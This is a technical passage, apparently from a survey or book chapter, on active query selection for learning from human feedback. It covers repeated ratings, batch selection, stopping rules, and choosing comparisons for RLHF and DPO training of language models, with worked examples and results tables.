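A system can also decide when to interrupt a person with a question. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), a robot asked people to choose between two possible actions during a task. It asked only when the answer had a high expected value. The method did better than the alternatives while asking fewer questions in a grid world, a driving simulation and a pushing task with a real robot. It assumes that the person answers immediately.

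### Rating the same item again

Suppose the query budget is 40 ratings and the rating noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the rater scores 40 items once each, each score has a standard error of 2. Scoring just ten of them four times each lowers the standard error of each item's average to 1 but leaves the other 30 items without a score.

When the aim is to find one good item, the better plan depends on how much the items differ. The table shows the average true value of the item that ranks first, in points above a typical item, calculated on the assumption that true values are independent and normally distributed.

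| Standard deviation of the true values | 40 items rated once | 10 items rated four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | **1.09** |
| 2 | **3.06** | 2.75 |
| 4 | **7.73** | 5.97 |

The two plans perform equally well at a standard deviation of about 1.4, where noise accounts for two thirds of the variation in single ratings. At lower standard deviations, a high single score is mostly luck, so it is better to check fewer items more carefully.

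If the goal is an accurate reward model for all 40 items, spreading the ratings is always better under these assumptions, because an item's first rating removes more uncertainty than its second. If the true values have a standard deviation of 2, the average remaining variance is 2.0 when every item gets one rating, and 3.2 when ten items get four ratings each and the rest get none.

A system that chooses questions one at a time can cover many items quickly and then return to the few that might be best. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) developed a method of this kind in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combining thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons. In a simulation with 80 items and fairly accurate raters, it used almost the whole first half of the budget for ratings and most of the second half for comparisons.

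That result required a correct estimate of the noise. When the system underestimated the raters' accuracy, its loss (how much less valuable its chosen items were than the best ones) was 41% higher. Good items received a thumbs-up 97.5% of the time, but the system's estimate was 84%. Several good items soon had a run of favourable ratings, which pushed the system's confidence in them too high. It then started comparing them early and asked too few questions about the rest.

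Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, worked out when a repeat is the best next step for a Gaussian process that has to be accurate everywhere. The total reduction in model variance from rating item $o$ is

$$g(o)=\frac{\int c(o,x)^2\,dx}{v(o)+r(o)},$$

where $c(o,x)$ is the covariance between $o$ and any other item $x$ given the answers so far, $v(o)$ is the model variance of $o$, and $r(o)$ is its noise variance. Their condition amounts to repeating an item if its $g$ is at least as high as that of every new item.

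The condition rarely holds for unrelated items. In the grasp example, a second rating of the same grasp reduces the total variance by 0.09, while a first rating of a new grasp reduces it by 0.8. The new grasp would be the worse choice only if its noise variance were above 10, compared with 0.25 for the rated one. The condition is more likely to hold when items are so similar that existing ratings already cover most of them, or when some items are much noisier than others. Binois and colleagues found that when the noise is the same everywhere, repeats mostly occur at the edges of the range of possible items.

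Repeats also help to estimate the noise, since two ratings of the same item can differ only because of it. They save computing time too, because a Gaussian process gives exactly the same predictions if we replace each group of repeats with its average and divide the noise variance by the number of ratings in the group. Computing time then grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, so 40 ratings of ten items take about a sixty-fourth of the time that 40 ratings of 40 items do.

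Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Gaussian Process Optimization by Evaluating a Few Unique Candidates Multiple Times*, repeat on purpose for this reason. Their algorithm picks an item with a normal acquisition function, such as the upper confidence bound, then evaluates it

$$\left\lfloor\frac{C^2-1}{v}\right\rfloor$$

times before choosing another. With $C^2=2$, an item with a model variance of 0.2 gets five evaluations in a row, and one with a variance of 0.05 gets twenty. The guarantee on regret grows at the same rate as it does without repeats.

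The noise threshold does the opposite by blocking questions about items with a small model variance. Calandriello and colleagues count regret over every evaluation, so evaluating a good option again adds little regret. Switching options may also be expensive if a laboratory has to recalibrate its instruments. But with a tight budget of human answers, twenty ratings of an item whose model variance is already small would be a waste.

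### Several answers to one comparison

Collecting several answers per item and taking a majority vote is the most common way to ensure label quality in machine learning, according to *Minority Reports* (2025). Repeating questions this way is a poor use of a small budget if new comparisons are available and raters are reasonably good. If each rater is right 75% of the time and both options are equally likely to be better, one answer on each of three unrelated pairs gives 0.57 bits in total, while three answers on one pair give 0.45 bits. Reducing those three answers to a majority vote leaves 0.37 bits, because the vote treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous verdict.

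*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) gives theoretical support for labelling many examples once, rather than fewer examples several times, if worker quality exceeds a threshold.

A reward model needs repeated questions less than a model that learns each pair separately, because every comparison that includes a response helps the reward model learn about that response. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a case in which hidden values exist. With $K$ responses and the same total number of answers, the pair-by-pair model's upper bound on the error is larger than the reward model's by a factor on the order of $\sqrt{K}$, or roughly ten for 100 responses.

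Studies of AI evaluation differ on whether to collect more than one rating per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when people rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible for the same total budget. The second paper's simulations account for variation among responses to the same item, which single ratings can't reveal. Neither paper tested how to allocate ratings when training a reward model.

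Repeats are necessary when disagreement itself matters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tries to match the share of people who prefer each response, so it could use only datasets in which at least two annotators had judged every response. Many datasets lack such repeats. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined data from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. For pairs of models with at least 200 clear judgements, over 99.9% of prompts had only one judgement per pair.

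A compromise is to repeat only the questions whose answers look suspicious. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) uses an acquisition function to find labels that may be wrong and sends them back to be checked. Its analysis shows that this lowers the share of wrong labels even if the same annotator checks them. This works for lapses of attention, but a rater who has misunderstood the instructions will probably make the same mistake again.

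### Choosing a batch

If a system asks one question at a time, it can use all the earlier answers to choose the next question. But the rater has to wait while the system refits its model and searches for that question, and several raters can't work in parallel. Many systems therefore choose a batch of questions before seeing any of that batch's answers.

Taking the ten highest-scoring questions is a bad way to choose a batch. Very similar questions have similar scores, so the nearest neighbours of the top question usually rank just below it. The acquisition function scores each question as if it were the only one to be asked, although an answer to one would largely answer the others.

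Suppose two grasps have a model variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9, and the noise variance is 0.25. Rating either grasp alone would give 1.16 bits, but after one is rated, rating the other gives only 0.63. An unrelated grasp with a variance of 0.8 would give less on its own, at 1.04 bits, but it is the better second choice because the first rating doesn't reduce that amount.

For numerical ratings, a Gaussian process offers a simple correction. Its variance doesn't depend on the rater's answers, so the system can pick the top item, update the variances as if the answer had arrived, and then pick the next. Goldberger and Rudi build their batches similarly, but use an approximation because their raters give binary answers.

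Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, compared several corrections for comparisons. Their system generated 500,000 random pairs of robot paths, kept the 200 with the highest information gain and had to choose ten. Checking every possible set of ten would take more than $10^{16}$ calculations, so they tried quicker rules:

- **Greedy selection** takes the ten pairs with the highest information gain.
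- **Medoids** sorts the 200 pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair from each.
- **Boundary medoids** does the same, but uses only pairs on the outer edge of the set, which are further apart.
- **Successive elimination** finds the two most similar pairs, deletes the one with less information gain, and repeats this until ten are left.
- **A determinantal point process (DPP)** gives every possible batch a score that rewards both information and variety.

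For a batch of two queries, the DPP score is proportional to

$$(q_i\,q_j)^a\,(1-S_{ij}^2),$$

where $q$ is the information gain of a query, $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two queries on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a$ sets the weight of information relative to variety. With $a=1$, two queries worth 0.5 bits each with a similarity of 0.95 score 0.02. Replacing one of them with a query worth 0.4 bits and a similarity of 0.3 raises the score to 0.18. The system builds the batch by repeatedly adding the query that raises the score most.

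The tests used five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions per task and raters who never made mistakes. The DPP learned the reward best in four tasks, and successive elimination learned it best in the fifth, a moon landing. Greedy selection came last overall, even though it chose the questions that looked most informative individually.

Choosing queries in batches took about three seconds per query, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when choosing them one at a time. This is partly because the one-at-a-time system searched a continuous space for the best paths instead of choosing from a ready-made list. That search also failed to find good questions in two of the tasks. Biyik and colleagues would expect the one-at-a-time system to need fewer queries than the DPP batch method if both used the same list.

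Ten people also answered 150 questions, chosen by successive elimination, on each of two tasks. Judging by eye, about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and 100 for tossing an object into the preferred basket. The study did not include another selection rule for comparison.

A simpler rule in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, first keeps the most uncertain pairs, then picks a subset of them so that every kept pair is close to one in the subset. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses methods from experimental design to select whole batches of questions, so that people can answer them in parallel.

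Large batches still give worse results than small ones, even when their questions are varied, because the system chooses each question without seeing the answers to the others in the batch. Goldberger and Rudi measured this effect on three problems by splitting the same budget into different numbers of rounds. The loss was 5% to 8% higher with 32 rounds than with one question at a time, and 31% to 145% higher with four rounds. For reward models that judge language-model responses, *Reviving The Classics* (2025) suggests small batches and frequent retraining, because refitting a small network to 10,000 answers takes only a few minutes.

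### When to stop

Most systems stop when a fixed query budget runs out. A budget is easy to plan and pay for, but it can end too early on a hard task and collect unnecessary answers on an easy one.

The simplest alternative is to stop when the largest expected improvement falls below a threshold. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that no option in the search region can then beat the current best by more than a fixed multiple of the threshold, provided the true values lie within the model's confidence limits.

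Rating noise can make this rule stop too early. In the earlier example, the best score was 7.0 and the largest expected improvement was 0.38. If the true value of the item with that score was 6.5, the largest expected improvement would have been 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, a single rating that was too high would have ended the search.

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) ties the threshold to the cost of a question, so the search stops when no question's expected improvement is worth its cost. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, estimates that each human comparison in the project cost between $0.10 and $0.70. If one point of improvement is worth a dollar, an expected improvement of 0.38 points justifies a question at $0.10 but not at $0.70. It is hard to put a price on an improvement in a grasp or a response.

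The knowledge gradient measures the value of only one more answer, so it can be zero even when several answers together would be useful. Goldberger and Rudi found that a system using it often got stuck in this way. In all 24 of their set-ups, the loss was higher without a fallback rule for these cases, by between 4% and 701%. A system that stopped whenever the knowledge gradient was zero would therefore have stopped when further answers could still be useful.

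*Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) proposes stopping when the current best option has at least a $1-\delta$ probability of being within $\epsilon$ of the true best. The system can estimate this probability by drawing many possible sets of true values from the model. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, A is within one point of the best in about 80% of draws. If $\epsilon$ is one point and $\delta$ is 0.1, the system should keep asking because the probability must be at least 90%.

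This rule directly specifies how good the result should be, but the probability is only as reliable as the model, so an overconfident model will cause questioning to stop too soon. *Regret-Based $(\epsilon,\delta)$-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses an upper bound on regret to give a similar guarantee. It notes that some earlier rules can stop while regret is still large, and that others show only that no nearby option is better.

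All these rules are designed to find a single best option, whereas EPD is meant for learning a policy. On the simulated arm, its threshold ended the questions once the policy had converged. Stopping then saves answers but doesn't guarantee a good policy. If the policy has settled on a mediocre grasp and all its rollouts look alike, another rating will hardly change the next update, so EPD will also be low.

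It also helps if a system can start asking for ratings again, as the robot hand did when its thumb joint failed. If a fixed budget had already run out by then, the hand would have had to learn its new grasp from ratings of grasps it could no longer perform.

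## Selecting comparisons when training language models

The robot hand's acquisition function had 15 new grasps to choose from in each round. Language models produce far more candidates. If a model writes 16 responses to each of 200,000 prompts, there are 120 possible comparisons per prompt, or 24 million in total. There is also no single best option to search for, because a good response to one prompt is usually useless for another. Many systems therefore ask one question about every prompt, and the acquisition function decides only which two responses the rater sees.

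Computing exact uncertainty is impractical at this scale. A standard Gaussian process would take a billion times as long with 200,000 answers as with 200. A neural network avoids this growth in computing time, but treating all the parameters of a nine-billion-parameter reward model as jointly uncertain would require a covariance matrix with 81 quintillion entries.

### Many small heads on one backbone

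The usual substitute is a kind of ensemble that takes less compute to train. A reward model for text has a *backbone*, a large network that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a *head*, a small network that turns those numbers into a score. Training a hundred complete reward models would take a great deal of compute, so the system attaches many heads with different random starting weights to one backbone.

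*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the general term for such a design, *epistemic neural network* (ENN). Besides its normal input, an ENN takes an *epistemic index* $z$, which selects one version of the model. In an ensemble, $z$ is the number of the head.

Using the same $z$ for both responses shows whether the uncertainty affects the comparison. Suppose one head gives two nearly identical responses scores of 2.0 and 1.9, and another gives them −1.0 and −1.1. The scores differ widely between heads, but both heads give the first response about a 52% chance of winning, so there is no model uncertainty about the comparison.

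Heads trained on the same answers can become too alike, even about responses unlike any that raters have compared. Many ENNs prevent this by adding a second small network to each head, with random weights that training never changes:

$$r(x,y,z)=f^{\text{trained}}_z(x,y)+f^{\text{fixed}}_z(x,y).$$

Near the existing comparisons, the trained part learns to compensate for the fixed part. Training doesn't teach it to do this elsewhere, so the fixed parts keep the heads' predictions different there. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025), which uses ENNs to choose molecules, calls these fixed networks a key component of the design. A penalty for moving far from the initial random weights serves a similar purpose.

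### Offline and online RLHF

In *offline* RLHF, developers collect all comparisons of a fixed policy's responses before training on them. In *online* RLHF, the policy keeps generating new responses for raters to compare while it learns. As the policy improves, raters see better responses, and the reward model learns to tell good ones from very good ones. Li and Yan (2025) write in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that most RLHF systems are offline.

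In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared offline and online training at Google DeepMind. They started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned to imitate good responses but had not yet been through RLHF. The 200,000 training prompts covered topics such as writing, coding and maths, and the system asked one question about each prompt it used.

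A simulated rater answered these questions in place of people. It was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses and picked one at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model gives for those scores. The win rate comes from the same reward model. It is the average probability, over 1,000 prompts not used in training, that the reward model picks the trained policy's response over the starting policy's.

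The team tested four variants:

| Variant | Policy that writes the responses | Training | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the comparisons | Random |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | From scratch after every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online | The current policy | A small update after every 64 comparisons | Two of 16 responses at random |
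| Information-directed | The current policy | A small update after every 64 comparisons | The most informative pair among 16 responses |

All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF, and the information-directed variant did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. The newsletter *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* observes that the periodic and plain online variants improve on offline RLHF but don't match the information-directed variant.

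The tenfold saving therefore comes from online training and active selection together. Only the gap between the two online curves shows what better questions added, and it also includes any effect of the larger reward model. The periodic variant is at a disadvantage with small budgets because it doesn't train its first new policy until it has 25,600 comparisons.

### Picking two of sixteen responses

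For each prompt, the information-directed variant draws 16 responses from the current policy and calculates every head's prediction for all 120 pairs. It then asks about the pair whose predicted win probability varies most between heads:

$$(y,y')=\arg\max_{y,y'}\mathrm{Var}_z\Big[S\big(r(x,y,z)-r(x,y',z)\big)\Big].$$

This is the measure of model uncertainty that Fauvel and Chalk used with a Gaussian process, calculated here from 100 heads. Each head combines a fixed network with a trained one. Another head, trained in the usual way, provides the scores for updating the policy.

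The paper gives the example of a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", so the rater's choice shows which answer is right.

In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a different rule, double Thompson sampling with an ENN, did best. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) compared it with choosing pairs at random, for high predicted rewards, or for information. The reward model in that study learned from the raters' answers, but the language model stayed fixed. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also used Thompson sampling with an ENN, but trained the language model online.

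After each batch of 64 answers, Asghari and colleagues' system updates the reward model and then the policy. The policy update uses the pairs the rater compared and the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards for each prompt. The system then repeats this kind of update on 64 more prompts without asking the rater anything. One answer can therefore influence how the policy learns from many responses that no rater has compared.

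For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the update changes the probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon.$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ is the *affirmative nudge*. If the reward model gives $y$ an 80% chance of winning, a nudge of 0.05 changes the signals for the two responses from 0.3 and −0.3 to 0.35 and −0.25. The policy then learns slightly more from raising the better response than from suppressing the worse one.

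Without the nudge, the policy's win rate collapsed after a certain amount of online training. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or using a lower learning rate also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results. A penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent versions, whereas standard RLHF keeps it close to the starting policy.

The researchers also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online method.

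### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues project that with one million choices, their method would match offline RLHF with one billion. They fitted this formula to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ choices:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

The constant $a$ is the number of choices at which the formula gives a win rate of 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the win rate approaches 100%. If $b$ is 0.3, increasing the number of choices tenfold halves the remaining distance to 100%.

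To find the gain in efficiency, we can set the two formulas equal and solve for the number of offline choices $N$ that match $n$ information-directed ones:

$$N=a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{inf}}}\right)^{b_{\text{inf}}/b_{\text{off}}}.$$

The gain grows with the number of choices because the information-directed curve has the larger exponent. If the exponents were equal, the gain would stay at ten. For 20,000 choices to match 200,000 and one million to match one billion, $b_{\text{inf}}$ has to be about 2.2 times $b_{\text{off}}$.

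The projection is sensitive to that ratio. If we keep the tenfold gain at 20,000 choices but lower the ratio to 1.8, the gain at one million choices is about 230-fold. With a ratio of 2.5, it is about 3,500-fold. The projection also assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many choices as there were training prompts.

The formula assumes that the win rate can approach 100%, which is doubtful. When the starting policy already gives the correct answer, "Positive", an equally correct response wins only about half the time. If a tenth of the prompts are like this, the win rate can't rise above 95%, and the curves must flatten earlier than the formula predicts.

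The measured tenfold gain is much better supported, but it also depends on the simulated rater. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than Gemma so that its choices would be as hard to predict as human ones. However, its errors follow the same Bradley–Terry model that the system fits, and it doesn't simulate fatigue or changing standards. The same simulator also judges the final policies, so the test can't show whether people would prefer them.

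### Thirty models and nine selection rules

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) wanted to build a set of comparisons that would be useful for training other models. A policy's own responses are often similar in quality, so the researchers collected responses from 30 openly available models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. This gave 435 possible pairs of responses for each of about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing set of comparisons.

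The system worked through the prompts in batches of 64. An ENN with 20 heads predicted a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every response, and a selection rule picked one pair per prompt. The system then updated the heads with the answers. The simulated rater was Qwen 3 235B, a large language model that scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, and chose the response with the higher average. In a separate check, its choices matched people's choices 62.7% of the time.

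The table shows the nine rules and the average scores of the responses they selected. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) and DeltaUCB are the paper's own methods.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Responses scored per prompt | Score of preferred response | Score of other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
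| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen model, with the large one assumed better | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The top responses in two random draws of the scores | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | A cautious choice of best response and its most dangerous opponent | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
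| DRTS | The top response in one random draw and the bottom response in another | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest optimistic win probability | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

DeltaUCB maximises

$$S\big((\mu_i+m\sigma_i)-(\mu_j-m\sigma_j)\big),$$

the probability that $i$ beats $j$ if $i$ is as good as it plausibly could be and $j$ as bad. Both new methods choose pairs almost as far apart as MaxMin's, but need only two scores per prompt instead of 30.

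Melikidze and colleagues used each set of comparisons to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The next table gives the results in percentage points above the same model without this training. GSM8K tests school maths, IFEval tests instruction following, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common falsehoods, and AlpacaEval 2 estimates how often people would prefer the model's responses to a reference model's. RewardBench 2 tests the reward model.

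| Rule | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of the four | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 75.8 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 8.3 | 50.6 | 29.0 |
| Random | +2.4 | +2.8 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | +3.7 | −0.1 | +3.9 | +7.2 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| MaxMin | +2.2 | −1.6 | **+15.0** | +28.9 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | **+5.5** | +4.7 | +13.0 | **+31.6** | **+13.7** | +10.0 |
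| InfoMax | +1.1 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +1.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 | +3.7 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | +1.5 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +2.7 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | **+5.5** | **+5.0** | +14.3 | +25.9 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +4.0 | +2.5 | +13.7 | +28.1 | +12.0 | **+33.9** |

With DPO, the new methods improved the model almost three times as much as random selection did. AlpacaEval 2 has the largest effect on the mean, but without it DRTS still gains 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random selection.

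The new methods also needed fewer comparisons. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these methods did better than models trained on 60,000 chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by the three older uncertainty-based rules. The claim of comparable or better results from one-sixth of the data is based on this finding. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full original set.

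The advantage for reward models is less certain. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, the gain on RewardBench 2 averaged 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as for random selection. The higher figures in the table came from settings tuned on that benchmark, and random selection has no such settings. The gains with DPO were much more robust, averaging 11.4 and 10.1 points.

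The saving is also measured only in answers, and leaves out the estimated 600 GPU hours it took to generate 30 responses per prompt. That much computation is reasonable if specialists have to make the comparisons, but may not be if another language model can make them cheaply.

### Uncertain pairs and wide gaps

Melikidze and colleagues' results conflict with most of the acquisition functions covered so far, which favour questions whose answers are hard to predict, or comparisons between options that might each be the best. The new methods favour comparing a good response with a bad one, even though the system can usually predict the winner.

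Suppose a prompt has four responses and the ENN makes these predictions:

| Response | Predicted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.5 |

With $m=1$, MaxMinLCB compares A with B, the two strongest responses. InfoMax compares C with D, where the plausible win probabilities range from 50% to 98%. DeltaUCB compares A with D. The model already gives A a 98% chance of winning that comparison, so the answer can provide at most 0.13 bits of information.

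The comparison of A and D can still be good training material for DPO, because DPO uses a comparison as a training example as well as a measurement. Training makes the policy more likely to produce the preferred response and less likely to produce the other. A and D show a clear difference between good and bad, even if the rater's choice was already predictable. A and B are both good, so training on them lowers the probability of a good response. If a rater's choices follow Bradley–Terry, the rater will also pick the worse of these two 45% of the time.

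Melikidze and colleagues base their methods on the *delta learning hypothesis*, a 2025 proposal that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. DeltaQwen applies this hypothesis without collecting any judgments, and it had the highest mean score with DPO. But its pairs always come from the same two models, and its reward model was by far the worst.

Tests with different model pools also support the hypothesis. With responses from all 30 models, DRTS improved the mean score by 11.2 points. With only the 15 largest models, the gain fell to 1.7 points, because there were few bad responses to contrast with the good ones. With only the 15 smallest, the gain was 7.3 points. With five large models and five small ones, it was 9.0 points, with a third as many responses as the full pool.

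InfoMax's poor result with DPO has other possible causes. It mostly picked responses from small models, whose quality is erratic, so even the preferred responses averaged only 3.67 out of 5. It also calculates a separate range for each response, which ignores any uncertainty the two share. For the two nearly identical responses in the earlier example, InfoMax would calculate high uncertainty about which is better, whereas Asghari and colleagues' rule would give none. InfoMax's pairs were still informative enough to train reward models about as well as randomly selected pairs did.

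Asghari and colleagues avoid much of the conflict by using different pairs to train the reward model and the policy. Raters answer questions whose answers are uncertain, which improves the reward model. The policy then learns partly from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, so it gets pairs with wide gaps in score without using the query budget on them. DPO has no separate reward model, so the pairs that raters compare have to serve both purposes.

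The benefit of wide gaps also depends on the training algorithm. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. The table shows the gain in mean score.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +12.3 | +16.6 |
| UltraFeedback | +3.6 | +13.5 | **+18.1** |
| DeltaQwen | **+13.7** | +9.8 | +14.5 |
| InfoMax | +1.6 | −26.4 | +1.3 |
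| DRTS | +12.7 | **+15.8** | **+18.1** |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +12.6 | +17.5 |

With SimPO, DRTS beat random selection by only 1.5 points, about the standard deviation between runs, although it needed fewer comparisons. When InfoMax was used with IPO, the model's accuracy in maths fell from 76% to almost zero.

### Choosing comparisons for DPO

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, estimate uncertainty from the language model that DPO is training. The gradient $\nabla r$ of DPO's implied reward $r(x,y)$ shows how a small change in each parameter would change that reward. ActiveDPO describes a pair by the difference between the two gradients and scores it by how little earlier questions have covered that direction:

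$$\varphi=\nabla r(x,y)-\nabla r(x,y'),\qquad \text{score}=\sqrt{\varphi^{\top}V^{-1}\varphi}.$$

The matrix $V$ is the sum of $\varphi\varphi^{\top}$ over the pairs already selected. Suppose there are only two parameters, $V$ starts with 1 in each diagonal entry, and nine earlier pairs had $\varphi=(1,0)$. Another pair with the same $\varphi$ scores 0.32, while a pair with $\varphi=(0,1)$ scores 1. As with the variance of a Gaussian process, the system doesn't need an answer to update $V$, so it can update $V$ after each selection within a batch.

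A gradient for every parameter would take too much memory, so ActiveDPO calculates gradients only for a small set of added parameters. It then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the relations between gradients. It also scales all gradients to the same magnitude, because their magnitude depends on the length of the response.

The experiments used three models with two to seven billion parameters and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. In each round the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, from which the system selected 50. A reward model trained on human choices acted as the rater and also scored the results. ActiveDPO generally achieved higher rewards than random selection and two earlier active methods, although in one test it no longer led by the last round.

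One of the earlier methods, APLP, prefers pairs with a large difference in estimated reward. On one model it did well in the first round but ended up worse than random selection. Lin and colleagues suggest that large estimated differences are often wrong at first, so raters' answers correct them, but that once the estimates are accurate, the answers only confirm what the model has learned.

This is compatible with the success of wide gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback because the two methods measure the gap differently. For a pair with an implied reward gap of $g$ in the right direction, DPO's push is proportional to $1-S(g)$. When training begins, the policy is the same as the reference model, so $g$ is 0 for every pair and this factor is 0.5. ActiveUltraFeedback measures the gap with a separate reward model, so it can find pairs whose responses differ greatly in quality but that the policy hasn't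 yet learned to separate. APLP uses the policy's own estimates, so if it picks a pair with a gap of 4 in the right direction, the factor is only 0.02.

The most useful comparisons also depend on the model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of one model on different data, then trained each copy separately on three sets of comparisons. One set gave one copy its best win rate and the other its worst.

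### Exploration bonuses

An acquisition function can choose only from responses that the policy has written. If the policy almost never writes a certain kind of response, the rater won't see it, however good it might be. An *exploration bonus* changes the training objective so that the policy writes more responses whose value is uncertain:

$$\max_\pi\;\big[\text{fit to the raters' choices}\big]+\alpha\,\big[\text{bonus for uncertain responses}\big].$$

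This is the optimism of the upper confidence bound, applied to the policy instead of the choice of question.

A bonus for uncertainty can lead to the wrong comparisons. Li and Yan give an example with three possible responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. The bonus rewards uncertainty relative to a fixed baseline that mostly gives the good response. If raters haven't seen the good response yet, both bad responses are very uncertain relative to it, so the policy favours them. The system draws both responses from this policy and compares the two bad ones, which reveals nothing about how they compare with the good one.

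They prove that one such method has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck for about $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With $r_{\max}=1$ and a typical $\beta$ of 0.02, that is more than $10^{21}$ rounds.

If one of the two responses always comes from a fixed baseline and that baseline is poor, the new response nearly always wins, and the comparisons can't be used to distinguish a good response from a slightly better one. Li and Yan therefore compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy and measure the bonus against a baseline that changes during training. Their analysis covers a fixed set of responses without prompts.

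Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose DEPO, which bases the bonus on past comparisons. It measures coverage with the same kind of formula as ActiveDPO, but describes each response by the language model's internal activations instead of gradients. For a sampled response $y'$, the bonus is

$$S\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+b\right),$$

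where $b$ is larger if past comparisons contain few pairs like this one.

The strength of the push towards $y'$ depends on the slope of $S$, which is steepest at zero. If the policy gives a response such a low probability that the first term is −2, the slope is 0.10, and a $b$ of 2 raises it to 0.25. The bonus therefore makes the policy less likely to stop producing a response after too few comparisons. If the first term is zero, the same $b$ lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.10.

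Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model for three rounds with a reward model as the rater. They also trained a smaller model to write programs, and the program that passed more tests won each comparison. XPO and POPO are earlier methods with exploration bonuses. The table shows win rates for the first three evaluations and the percentage of problems solved for the others.

| Test | DPO, no bonus | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
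|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts like those in training | 72.5 | 72.9 | 73.2 | **74.1** |
| General prompts | 91.2 | 91.6 | 92.4 | **92.8** |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 | **41.6** |
| Easy programming problems | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.2 | **62.5** |
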